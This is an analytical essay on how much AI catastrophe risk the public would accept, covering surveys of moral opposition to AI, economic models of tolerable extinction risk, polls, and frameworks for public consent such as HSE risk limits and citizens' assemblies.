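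Chan and Kurtis also planned to test whether opponents act on their views. They set aside $100 for an organisation that campaigns against that use of AI, Stop Killer Robots for the weapons and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law for the judges. Participants could leave the donation unchanged for a 75-cent bonus, raise or lower it by $50 for a 50-cent bonus, or double or cancel it for no bonus. Those who didn't care could let a computer choose.

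This is better than a question with nothing at stake, but the stakes are tiny. Only one of the 1,500 participants, drawn at random, has their choice carried out. Doubling the donation costs that person 75 cents, which averages out to a twentieth of a cent per participant. Even someone only mildly opposed could pay that. Someone might also double the donation to the Lawyers' Committee because they admire its other civil rights work.

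### Does a firm answer mean a sacred value?

A respondent who says she would oppose AI legal tools even if they proved beneficial may not hold a sacred value. Her answer could have several other explanations.

Someone who says she would reject an AI tool whatever its benefit may doubt that the benefit is real. When a survey tells her to imagine proof that the tools are beneficial, she may think of marketing claims from the company that sells them. Her refusal is then a judgment about the evidence. Some respondents to Baron and Leshner's wheat survey had similar doubts.

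The survey may also have offered the wrong remedy. An illustrator who opposes AI art because companies trained their models on artists' work without paying could honestly answer that no benefit to the public would change her mind. But she might change her mind if the companies paid. She counts as insensitive to consequences, even though her objection depends on whether artists are treated fairly. Part of her answer is therefore a protest response, as defined earlier.

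A third possibility is that she is wrong about herself. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues have the best evidence on this, because they invited participants from two of their surveys back 75 and 573 days later for a task. The task involved grading, as another version of the preprint explains, and participants could do better for themselves by using AI. Each standard deviation of extra moralisation in the original survey went with 42% less use of AI. (A standard deviation is a measure of spread. In a typical bell-shaped distribution, about one person in six lies more than one standard deviation above the average.)

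The survey answers predicted behaviour a year and a half later, so people seem to have meant them. But the same figure suggests that many moralisers were flexible, since someone following an absolute rule against AI wouldn't use it at all. If use falls by the same proportion with each standard deviation of moralisation, someone one standard deviation above the average would use AI 58 times for every 100 times an average participant did, and someone two standard deviations above would use it about 34 times (0.58 × 0.58 ≈ 0.34).

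Using AI to grade doesn't prove that someone was insincere in rejecting other uses of it. A person may think it wrong to have a romance with a chatbot but acceptable to let one mark an essay. To test that objection fairly, researchers would have to offer the person the use they had condemned, and raise the reward until they accepted or the study's budget ran out. The link between moralisation and later use could also have a common cause, such as distrust of AI or a lack of practice with it.

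If 60% of the people who oppose the most opposed use say they are immovable, they make up 26% of the public. If these doubts apply to half of them, because they are really sceptics, protesters or people who would relent in practice, 13% of the public remain. Both the 60% and the half are guesses, and nobody has measured the second. For the use that only 6% oppose, the same assumptions leave about 2%.

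In an essay described by Inzlicht, Oldemburgo de Mello also asks whether rejecting AI on principle is reasonable, given what we know about AI and about how people moralise. She accepts that it could be. The answer doesn't affect the number of refusers, because people with badly reasoned objections will turn down an offer just as firmly as people with sound ones.

### Refusing a use and refusing a risk

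The questions in these surveys were about whether an AI should teach, judge, paint, comfort or kill. None mentioned even a small chance that the same technology might cause a catastrophe. Friis and Riley, for example, described a better AI therapist only as better at therapy, which doesn't make it any safer for people who never use it.

A person can easily reject a particular use of AI but accept AI risk in return for a benefit, or the reverse. A churchgoer who would never confess to a machine may accept a one-in-a-million risk of disaster for a cure for cancer. A programmer who uses AI all day may think that nobody has the right to impose that risk on her children. So the range of 22% to 44% for the most opposed use can't replace the figure of 15 people in 100 who refused every payment in the earlier compensation example.

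The survey measure of insensitivity to quantity could still be informative about risk. If people who moralise AI are insensitive to quantity, they might object as strongly to a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe as to a 1 in 1,000 chance, and making the system safer would do little to change their minds. Or their moral rule might cover only what the machine does, and so not apply to an unlikely accident. Researchers could find out by asking the same people about both quantity and the risk of accidents.

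People who object to a particular use of AI are also easier to accommodate than people who object to its risk of catastrophe. A parish can keep its priest, and a patient can ask for a human therapist. Parliament could ban AI judges, which would satisfy anyone who objected only to being judged by a machine. But the same model would still be running elsewhere, so the ban would not reduce the risk of catastrophe for people who objected to that.

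## How large a risk of catastrophe would people accept for very large benefits?

Someone who objects to the risk of catastrophe might still accept it if the benefits were large enough. People who want rapid AI development promise very large benefits, including cures for most diseases and incomes many times higher than today's. Economists have calculated how much extinction risk a person should accept for such benefits, given the preferences economists usually assume. Pollsters have often asked the public about AI and extinction, but rarely about this tradeoff.

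### Forty years of growth and a one-in-three chance of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones sets out the simplest version of the problem. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, about five times the American average of the past 150 years, and that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use it. Jones made up the 1% to show how the trade-off works. He also assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and that consumption stays level forever afterwards.

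He starts from a value of a statistical life of $10 million. Spread over a 40-year-old's remaining 40 years, it comes to $250,000 a year, about six times average consumption of $40,000. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, and death counts as zero, then wellbeing today is 6, and after *T* years of AI it is

6 + ln(consumption ÷ today's consumption) = 6 + 0.10 × *T*

One more year of AI adds 0.10 to wellbeing. It also adds a 1% chance of losing all of it, so it is worth continuing as long as

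0.10 > 0.01 × wellbeing

The best time to stop is when wellbeing reaches 0.10 ÷ 0.01 = 10, which takes 40 years from a starting level of 6. By then consumption is e⁴, or about 55 times today's, and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−0.4), or 67%. Somebody with these preferences would therefore accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for the growth.

The result is sensitive to the assumed risk. If the risk were 2% a year instead of 1%, the stopping point would be 0.10 ÷ 0.02 = 5. Wellbeing today is 6, already above that, so the best choice would be never to start. Even at 1%, the gain is smaller than a 55-fold rise in consumption suggests, because a 67% chance of a wellbeing of 10 is worth 6.7, only slightly more than today's 6.

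In this example, one in three is the best amount of risk to take, but such a person would tolerate more. If the 55-fold rise were a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, she would accept any risk below 40%, since a 60% chance of 10 is as good to her as a certain 6.

### When money stops helping

The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses its value to somebody who already has plenty. Economists measure this with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ (gamma). At γ = 1, which corresponds to the logarithm, wellbeing can rise without limit. At γ = 2 it can never rise above 7, as in the earlier example of the woman who refuses a 1-in-7 risk of death at any price. With the risk still at 1% a year, Jones finds that she should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. At γ = 3 she should stop after about two and a half years, with a 2% chance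 of extinction.

Jones considers γ = 1 a less appealing assumption. At that value, a person offered infinite consumption would accept any risk short of certain extinction.

In a richer version of the model, using AI carries a one-time risk of extinction at the start. If humanity survives, either growth rises from 2% to 10% a year or consumption immediately becomes infinite. AI may also cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth taking in each case.

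| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

For someone with γ of 2 or 3, unlimited wealth hardly changes the answer, but a longer life changes it a great deal. The reason is that extinction and ordinary death take away the same thing, years of life, and the value of extra years doesn't shrink as people get richer. The effect is easy to check. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year after allowing for births. With a death rate of 1%, a constant wellbeing *u* adds up over time to *u* ÷ 0.02 = 50*u*. With a death rate of 0.5%, it adds up to *u* ÷ 0.015 = 66.7*u*. The longer lives are worth a risk *p* if

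(1 − *p*) × 66.7 > 50

which means any *p* below 25%, even if nobody becomes a dollar richer.

The case for accepting a large risk depends mainly on medical benefits. A fairly risk-averse person has reason to accept a few per cent risk of catastrophe if a developer promises abundance, and far more if the developer can credibly promise to halve the death rate. Nobody has shown that AI will halve the death rate, and a cure for one disease would justify a much smaller risk.

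### Why other economists arrive at 0.28%

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate the largest acceptable risk of extinction from an AI that takes over running the economy. In their model, growth accelerates if the AI's aims match human interests, and everyone dies at once if they don't. With growth of 30% a year, a discount rate of 3% and logarithmic wellbeing, the largest acceptable risk is 45%. With risk aversion of 1.5, which they regard as realistic, it falls to 0.28%.

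The 0.28% is far below anything in Jones's table, although the risk aversion it assumes, 1.5, lies between his values of 1 and 2. The difference comes largely from the two calculations' assumptions about how good life already is. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be worth nothing. At a risk aversion of 1.5, this makes one year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones uses 6. Someone who valued her life that highly would pay roughly 70 times as much for a small gain in safety as the American figures suggest. The 0.28% limit is therefore probably too strict, though the direction of the result agrees with Jones's.

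### Accepting a gamble and paying to escape it

Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, if wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, it would be worth giving up at least about 70% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. In the case with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the figure is 87.5%.

It seems odd that a person who would accept a 45% risk should pay so much to remove one of 10%. But both answers come from the same scale of wellbeing. Take the person in Jones's simple example, who would just accept a 40% risk in return for a 55-fold rise in consumption. Suppose she has taken the offer, and before anyone knows how it will turn out, somebody offers to remove the risk for a share *s* of her new consumption. She gains by agreeing as long as

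10 + ln(1 − *s*) > 6

so she would give up as much as 98%. That would put her back at today's standard of living, in perfect safety, which is exactly what she had before she took the gamble. Anybody who quotes the large tolerated risk as a reason to press ahead ought to quote the payment too, because the preferences that justify the gamble also justify spending most of the winnings on making it safer.

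Giving up Growiec and Prettner's 87.5% of consumption is less of a sacrifice than it sounds, for a similar reason. If the economy grew 30% a year, a person who gave up that share would return to today's consumption within about seven years and keep getting richer after that.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI is coming and estimates what its safety is worth to people alive now. If avoiding one expected death is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country's annual output per person. He compares this with Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of roughly 0.3% and cost the United States about 4% of a year's output in lost economic activity.

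How much to spend also depends on how much risk the spending would remove. In his baseline, Jones assumes a 1% risk. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's national output would remove a quarter. He concludes that the country should spend 15.8% of its output every year for a decade, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%. When he varied the assumptions in 10 million simulations, the best amount averaged 8.1% of output, and it was zero in a third of them.

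These shares look too high under the assumptions in Jones's March 2025 draft. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, while lowering each person's risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 if preventing a death is worth $10 million. The draft seems to mix units, valuing a life in years of consumption while treating ten years of spending as one year. The $100,000 figure doesn't depend on that calculation. It supports heavy spending on safety if researchers can find measures that remove more risk per dollar than Jones assumes, and nobody knows whether they can.

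### Grandchildren, and the option of waiting

A common objection is that such calculations ignore future generations, and the baseline in Jones's spending paper does give them no weight. When Jones counts as many future people as are alive today, the best spending share rises from 15.8% to 29.5%.

*The A.I. Dilemma* does count later generations, but at a discount. In Growiec and Prettner's 3% case, discounting leads to the strange conclusion that an AI certain to kill everyone would be worth building if the deaths were at least 196 years away, or only 42 years if wellbeing is logarithmic.

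Giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on what AI provides. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate falls, because an almost endless future is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, Jones finds that the acceptable risk can instead rise above 90%. Births continue at the same rate in his model, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster, and he counts every additional life as a gain. Somebody who cares whether humanity continues, but not how many people there are, would not count those lives as a gain and would keep the lower figure.

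Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though he acknowledges that many people would disagree. One reason to disagree, given by Growiec and Prettner, is that people who risk their own lives can leave children behind, whereas in an extinction the children die too.

The most practical objection is that both models compare AI now with no AI at all. Jones notes that it may be better to wait until researchers have made the technology safer. Waiting changes the sum completely. Let *U* be the value of the good future, *p* the risk of going ahead today, *q* the smaller risk after a delay, and *d* the share of the value that people lose by waiting. Going ahead today is better only if

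(1 − *p*) × *U* > (1 − *q*) × (1 − *d*) × *U*

*U* cancels from both sides, so the condition no longer depends on how good the future would be. For small risks, the condition is roughly that *p* − *q* is less than *d*.

If AI would cut the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, delaying it by a year would add about half a percentage point to each person's risk of death. On health grounds alone, the delay is worth it if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point. Lost income would raise that threshold a little. A delay has no benefit if nobody makes the technology safer in that time, or if only one company pauses while its rivals carry on.

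### Whose appetite for risk?

The calculations apply the average value of life, $10 million, to everybody. Jones points out that poor people should be more willing to take the risk, because extra income matters more to them. With γ = 2 and a risk of 1% a year, somebody who lives on half the average American's consumption would do best to use AI for 11 years, at an 11% risk of extinction. The average person would do best to stop after four and a half years, at a 4% risk, and someone who consumes 60% more than average shouldn't use it at all.

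The risk a person would accept also depends on age and health. The model applies the same 1% death rate to everyone, but a seriously ill woman of 80 has far more to gain from a medical breakthrough than her healthy granddaughter, and fewer years to lose. The models also assume that everyone shares in the growth. A person who expects none of it has no reason to accept any risk for it.

In practice, the choice may fall to a few company heads and politicians. Growiec and Prettner suspect that such people are exceptionally tolerant of existential risk, and that competition pushes them to take even more of it. In a similar aside about the 33% result, in slides for a talk, Jones (2025) asks whether entrepreneurs may not be very risk averse. If so, a founder could sincerely believe that the gamble is good for humanity when it suits only people as tolerant of risk as he is.

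People who would accept an 11% risk of catastrophe and people who would accept none all face the same risk, and no calculation based on an average person can determine whose answer should prevail.

### The question that polls leave out

No published survey of a representative sample appears to have asked people the highest chance of catastrophe they would accept in exchange for a stated benefit, such as a halved death rate. It is therefore unknown whether the typical answer would be nearer to a third, 4% or zero.

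Existing polls cover other questions, such as whether to pause AI research. In Rethink Priorities' survey of 2,444 American adults in April 2023, weighted to match the population, an estimated 51% supported a pause on some kinds of AI research, 25% opposed one and 20% were neutral. The survey took place early in the public debate, and support for a pause doesn't show how much risk people would accept. Someone who would accept a 5% risk may still want a pause if she thinks it will lower the risk to 1%, and someone who would accept no risk may oppose a pause because she expects other countries to ignore it.

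More recently, the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reported that two-thirds of American adults thought advanced AI was likely (a chance of 61% or more) to cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed it without proper safeguards. The institute ran the survey itself and campaigns on the issue. The question is also a poor measure of how people see the risk that remains after safeguards, because it assumes proper safeguards are missing, and "significant harm" could mean much less than extinction.

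### Likely, but not a priority

In June 2026 the American magazine The Argument published a poll of 3,008 registered voters. According to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% thought AI was likely to lead to human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as one of their top two issues.

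That means more than nine in ten people who expected extinction put at least two other issues first. Only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and made AI a priority, so most of the 6% who prioritized AI had other reasons, perhaps jobs. The headline's claim that the rest "don't care" goes too far, because voters could pick only two issues and may well care about AI but still choose the cost of living and health care.

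Whether AI comes to mind as a cause of extinction depends on the question. When Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people to list the three most likely causes of human extinction within a century, without suggesting any, an estimated 9% of British adults mentioned AI, about as many as mentioned natural disasters. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 respondents and found that messages about existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, while those about risks to jobs and children did best.

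Estimates of the danger can also change quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads an institute that studies the danger and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes and then took questions and counterarguments. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it.

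The respondents were about half of the audience at a talk with that title, which they had chosen to attend, and one of the researchers was the speaker, so their estimates can't stand for the public's. Still, a number that rises by 20 percentage points in an hour is a weak basis for a decision about consent.

The way a question is asked may push people towards a number. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in a survey of AI researchers because so many of its questions assumed an existential threat. A survey about acceptable risk would have the same problem. For example, 5% seems cautious on a scale from 0 to 50%, but reckless when the scale stops at 1%.

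### Estimating, worrying and accepting

These polls measure an estimate or a worry, and neither shows what risk a person would accept. The difference is easiest to see by giving each person two numbers. Let *p* be her estimate of the risk and *p\** the largest risk she would take for the benefits on offer. She accepts if

*p* < *p\**

The polls on extinction measure how likely people think it is (*p*), while the economic models calculate the highest risk worth accepting for the benefits (*p\**). Two voters who both put the risk at 5% will disagree about going ahead if one would accept 10% and the other only 1%, and the voter with the lower limit may be the less worried of the two.

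A change in *p*, a person's estimate of the risk, alters her decision only if it crosses the highest risk she would accept. Somebody at the Harvard talk who would accept at most a 5% risk should have refused when she thought it was 50%, and should still refuse at 70%. Similarly, a developer who persuades the public that the risk is 2% rather than 10% will win over only the people whose limit lies between those figures. People who would refuse any risk will stay opposed, as will those who don't respond to the size of a small probability.

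How much people worry about a risk doesn't show whether they would accept it. People worry about things that are close, vivid and possible to influence. A man who thinks extinction is likely in his grandchildren's lifetime may not mention it when a pollster asks about his priorities, but that doesn't mean he accepts the risk. He can't do anything about it and has more immediate concerns, such as rent. A mother who worries a lot about AI may still accept a 1% chance of disaster if AI offers a cure for her son's illness.

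People who market AI and people who campaign against it both have a motive to conflate these answers. The 94% who didn't put AI first might still find the danger unacceptable, and the 27% of voters who expect extinction might still accept the benefits.

### How bad would extinction be?

The risk a person will accept depends partly on how much worse she thinks extinction is than other disasters. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this judgment with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everybody. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. They then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead.

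Judged by the number of deaths alone, going from no catastrophe to 80% of people dying is worse than going from 80% to 100%. Parfit thought the second step was worse, because survivors could rebuild, while extinction would end humanity's future permanently. Among participants who read the unaltered question, only 23% of the British and 19% of the Americans agreed with him. Others read altered versions.

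| Version | British participants who judged extinction uniquely bad | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors eventually reach a utopia | 77% | 67% |

(Shares of those who ranked the outcomes as expected.)

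Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate suffering and rarely think about the lost future unless prompted. They surveyed 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. The average ages were around 37 and only 35% of the British group were women, but the pattern was similar in both countries. Among Oxford students, the utopian version raised the share from 37% to 77%.

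Without a prompt, then, most people count deaths much as Jones does. But Schubert and colleagues compared disasters of different sizes, all certain to happen. They didn't ask people to choose between a 10% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of one person in ten, so the results don't settle whether the public shares Jones's view that the two are equal.

The same research shows how much answers depend on what people focus on. In an earlier survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues asked whether reducing the risk of extinction deserved government money more than education, health care and social security did. People on average favored reducing extinction risk, with a score of 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral. But hardly anyone brought up AI when The Argument's poll asked which issues mattered most.

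The prospect of a very good future could raise or lower the risk people accept. In the utopian version of the experiment, humanity reaches that future as long as it survives, so people who imagine it see more to lose. AI companies present it as the reward for taking the risk. As the promised future gets better, people who think only AI can deliver it should accept a larger risk, while people who think humanity could get there anyway, more slowly or with safer systems, should accept a smaller one. If a survey describes the cures and the wealth but not what happens if people decline the risk, each respondent has to make her own assumption about the alternative.

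## What would count as public consent?

A survey can record the risk each person would accept, but releasing an AI system is a single decision that applies to everyone. Somebody has to turn millions of different answers into one yes or no, and the result can depend on the rule they use.

Suppose a developer wants to release an AI system in a country of 50 million people. The system would prevent 5,000 deaths from disease a year by speeding up medical research. It would also have a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing an accident that kills a million people. On average that is 100 deaths a year, which adds 2 in a million to each person's yearly risk of death. These numbers are illustrative, and we assume for now that everybody believes them.

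| Rule | The proposal passes if | Effect of people who refuse any payment | Measure used | Result here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual veto | Every resident agrees | One is enough to stop it | WTA | Fails |
| Kaldor–Hicks test | The winners could compensate the losers | Depends on the value an analyst gives them | WTP or WTA | Passes, unless refusers count for a great deal |
| Majority vote | More than half vote for it | One vote each | Neither | Depends on the voters |
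| Regulator with published limits | The risk is within the limits and as low as practicable | They can't stop it alone, but the limits protect them too | Mainly WTP | Fails, if a British limit for industrial accidents extends to AI |
| Citizens' assembly | A random group recommends it after hearing evidence | They can argue their case before the group decides | Neither | Depends on the group, which may add conditions |

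### When everyone has a veto

A surgeon needs the patient's consent, and normally nobody else can give it. Applying the same rule to a whole country would give every resident a veto. The relevant measure is willingness to accept (WTA), because the developer would have to meet each person's price. If 15% of people would refuse any sum, as in the earlier example of 100 people, any one of 7.5 million residents could stop the release.

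Some people would also falsely claim that no sum is enough. Because the developer needs every signature, the last person to sign could demand millions, so someone who would settle for $100 has a reason to hold out for more.

The standard objection to a universal veto, as to any strict right to be free of added risk, is that it would forbid ordinary activities. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), a policy document from the UK Health and Safety Executive, puts the risk of death from electricity at around one in a million a year. Electricity also saves many more lives by providing light and heat and running life-support machines. Under a universal veto, one frightened person could have denied it to the whole country. But patients who need the new medicines couldn't veto a decision to withhold them.

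One reply is to exempt trivial risks. HSE's guideline for "broadly acceptable" risks is one in a million a year, which would exempt many everyday activities. But small risks add up, and somebody exposed to 1,000 activities at that level would have about a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying from one of them each year. A limit on each person's risk also doesn't reflect how many people would die together, so a one-in-a-million yearly chance of everybody in the country dying would just meet the guideline.

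### Adding up gains and losses

The Kaldor–Hicks test, the cost-benefit criterion described earlier, doesn't require anyone to agree or the winners to compensate the losers. The example system passes easily, whether the added risk is measured by willingness to pay (WTP) or willingness to accept compensation (WTA). At $10 million per death prevented, its medical benefits are worth $50 billion a year. Measured by WTP, the added risk costs each resident $20, or $1 billion in total. If WTA is 5.1 times as high, the average ratio for health and safety, the cost is $102 each, or $5.1 billion in total.

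The 7.5 million refusers complicate this, because no finite sum expresses their WTA. An analyst could assign each of them a fixed value instead, but the proposal would then pass only if that value were below about $6,000 a year. Economic theory doesn't supply the right figure, so the analyst's choice would decide whether the proposal passes.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to adding up risks and benefits across different people. A person who takes a risk for a larger benefit receives both, so it makes sense for her to weigh one against the other. When one person gets the benefit and another bears the risk, the total can be positive even though the second person has no reason to agree. Hansson argues in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013) that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others, and that overriding this right requires more than a favourable total.

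His main condition is that the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. This is also a reply to the objection about ordinary life. Drivers endanger one another, but they all get to travel, so nobody has to ask permission for each trip. The AI proposal could meet the condition if everyone had access to the new treatments. It would not meet the condition if only the rich could afford them, even though the totals would still be $50 billion against $1 billion.

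In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asks why a state should forbid someone to harm others if he compensates them in full. One of his answers is that if the law let people break each other's arms and pay afterwards, everybody would be afraid, and those who were never attacked would not be compensated for their fear.

Nozick's other answer is that compensation that leaves a victim exactly as well off as before gives all the gains from the exchange to the other side, whereas someone who could refuse would have bargained for a share. In the example, a payment of $102 would just make up for the risk to an average resident, and the winners would keep almost $45 billion. A public with a real right to refuse might therefore ask for much more than its WTA.

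Nozick was less sure about very small risks. If people have a right not to be harmed, it is hard to say how likely a harm must be before imposing the risk violates that right. He also thought that people who ban a risky activity may owe something to those the ban disadvantages, such as an epileptic who may not drive. That principle is about people barred from ordinary activities, so it wouldn't obviously help an AI company.

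### Risks a person could accept beforehand

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the contractualist T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. By this standard, a refusal settles the matter only if there are good enough reasons for it. Scanlon compares people's complaints one at a time, so small conveniences for a million people can't add up to outweigh one person's death.

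For risks, the result depends on whether complaints are judged before or after the harm occurs. Scanlon argued in 1998 that the harm to a victim counts in full, however unlikely it was beforehand. He still allowed people to do risky things with reasonable care, since life would otherwise be impossible. In the example, his approach would make it hard to justify risking mass death for slightly cheaper software. The answer is less clear when the benefit is medicines, because a patient who dies without them has as serious a complaint as someone who dies in the accident.

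Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), looks instead at each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. Suppose a million children face a deadly virus. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a lasting disability. Another would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full protection, but would otherwise fail. About 1,000 children would die if doctors used the second vaccine, but every child may have good reason to prefer it. Frick thinks this makes the choice justifiable to each of them, including those who die.

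By this standard the AI proposal looks good on average, since it lowers a person's yearly risk of death by 100 in a million and adds only 2 in a million, but the benefit is much larger for the old than for the young. In a country with HSE's published British death rates for 1999, preventing 5,000 deaths would cut the death rate by about 1%. If the percentage cut were the same at every age, the yearly risk would fall by about 270 in a million for a man aged 65 to 74. For a girl aged 5 to 14 it would fall by only about 1 in a million, less than the 2 in a million that the accident risk adds. Her risk over a whole life would still fall if the benefits lasted, but for the first years she would bear a risk mainly for the benefit of older people.

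Frick also puts a limit on such gambles. A government might improve everybody's prospects by choosing a few people by lottery for fatal medical experiments. He rejects this because officials would eventually have to force a known person to take part, and they couldn't justify that to her by pointing to her earlier prospects. He therefore requires each stage of a plan to be justifiable to everyone at the time. If the AI developer discovered after release that a fault endangered one city, the company couldn't use the earlier case for the system to justify keeping it running.

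Like the exemption for trivial risks, looking at each person's prospects separately takes no account of how many people die together.

### Limits published by a regulator

HSE's approach to large industrial risks grew out of a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that the regulator publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable, so that the public and Parliament could respond. HSE's revised *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992) says that the people who bear the risks, and not experts alone, should make the final judgements. It also distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. People who tolerate a risk put up with it to get a benefit, and expect somebody to keep it under review and reduce it where possible.

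Under the framework, HSE rules out risks above an upper limit whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. For a member of the public, that limit is a 1-in-10,000 chance of death a year. Between that limit and 1 in a million, the operator has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the added safety is worth. At 2 in a million, the AI system in the example would be near the bottom of this range.

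A separate limit covers accidents that kill many people at once. An accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. If the limit became stricter in proportion to the number of deaths, the highest tolerable chance of an accident that kills a million people would be

(1/5,000) × (50 ÷ 1,000,000) = 1 in 100 million a year

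The example system's chance of 1 in 10,000 is 10,000 times higher.

The proportional rule is an assumption, and HSE warns that its limit may not suit even burst dams or crushes at sports grounds, let alone AI. The limit came from a political judgement about the industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the plants, and ministers deemed the risk just tolerable after improvements. No parliament appears to have made such a judgement about the chance of an AI catastrophe.

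When the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) compares the costs and benefits of a safeguard, it values the benefits by people's willingness to pay (WTP) for them. In 2001 it valued preventing a death at about £1 million, the figure used for road safety, and preventing a death from cancer at twice that. But it deliberately favours safety when it compares this value with the safeguard's cost. If a regulator made an AI developer spend up to five times the value of preventing the deaths, the result would be close to using willingness to accept (WTA), the compensation people would require to bear the risk.

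The limits protect people who refuse the risk as much as everyone else, but those people have no veto. HSE acknowledges that not everybody will agree to a tolerable risk. But if most people think society shouldn't run a risk at all, HSE may consider a ban even where experts regard the controls as adequate. Such public concern helped keep people under 18 out of certain jobs with high exposure to lead.

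AI developers have nothing comparable to these limits. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines risk tolerance as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI, but observes that companies currently set it implicitly through their choice of safeguards. It recommends that they consult the public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 developers against practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and the policies often used words such as "severe" without giving them a measurable meaning.

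AI companies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, which don't measure how likely harm is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours.

AI is difficult to assess because even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe seems infinitely serious. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) suggests using the ALARP principle to address this. That solves only part of the problem, because HSE applies ALARP to risks below its upper limit, and somebody still has to decide how large a chance of catastrophe is too large.

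Expert estimates suggest that the risk from AI could exceed any familiar limit. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. Even assuming that companies and governments adopted cost-effective safeguards, the experts gave five of these risks more than a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome within five years. Many risk frameworks would treat that chance as intolerable. Such estimates are far less reliable than failure rates for aircraft parts, but they would have to be several orders of magnitude too high for the risks to fall within HSE's limits.

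Experts also shouldn't assume that the public shares their view of the benefits. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in 2024 and found that 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 survey. The two groups largely agreed about the leading harms, so a regulator who relied on researchers' views could overestimate public support, mainly by overestimating how much people expect to gain.

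### Votes and assemblies

In a referendum, nobody has to name a price, and a refuser's vote counts the same as a vote based on a mild preference. A majority can therefore impose a serious loss on a minority for a small gain. The result also depends on who may vote. The Swiss town and its surrounding canton, for example, disagreed about nuclear waste. In the AI example, the 70-year-old man with the most to gain can vote, but the 10-year-old girl who bears a net risk in the first years can't.

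A citizens' assembly gives a smaller group more time to consider the question. Organisers choose its members at random, usually to match the population in age, sex and education. The members question experts and discuss the issue before making recommendations. Those who would refuse the risk can explain why, and the others can respond by proposing conditions, such as an independent inspector or a date for another vote. These conditions may matter more than whether the assembly accepts the risk.

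But people outside the assembly haven't agreed to anything, and a small group's views can differ from the public's by chance. If 55% of the country would support the release after the same discussion, a random assembly of 100 would have a majority against it about 13% of the time. An assembly is therefore better suited to improving a proposal before a parliament or the voters decide than to consenting for the public.

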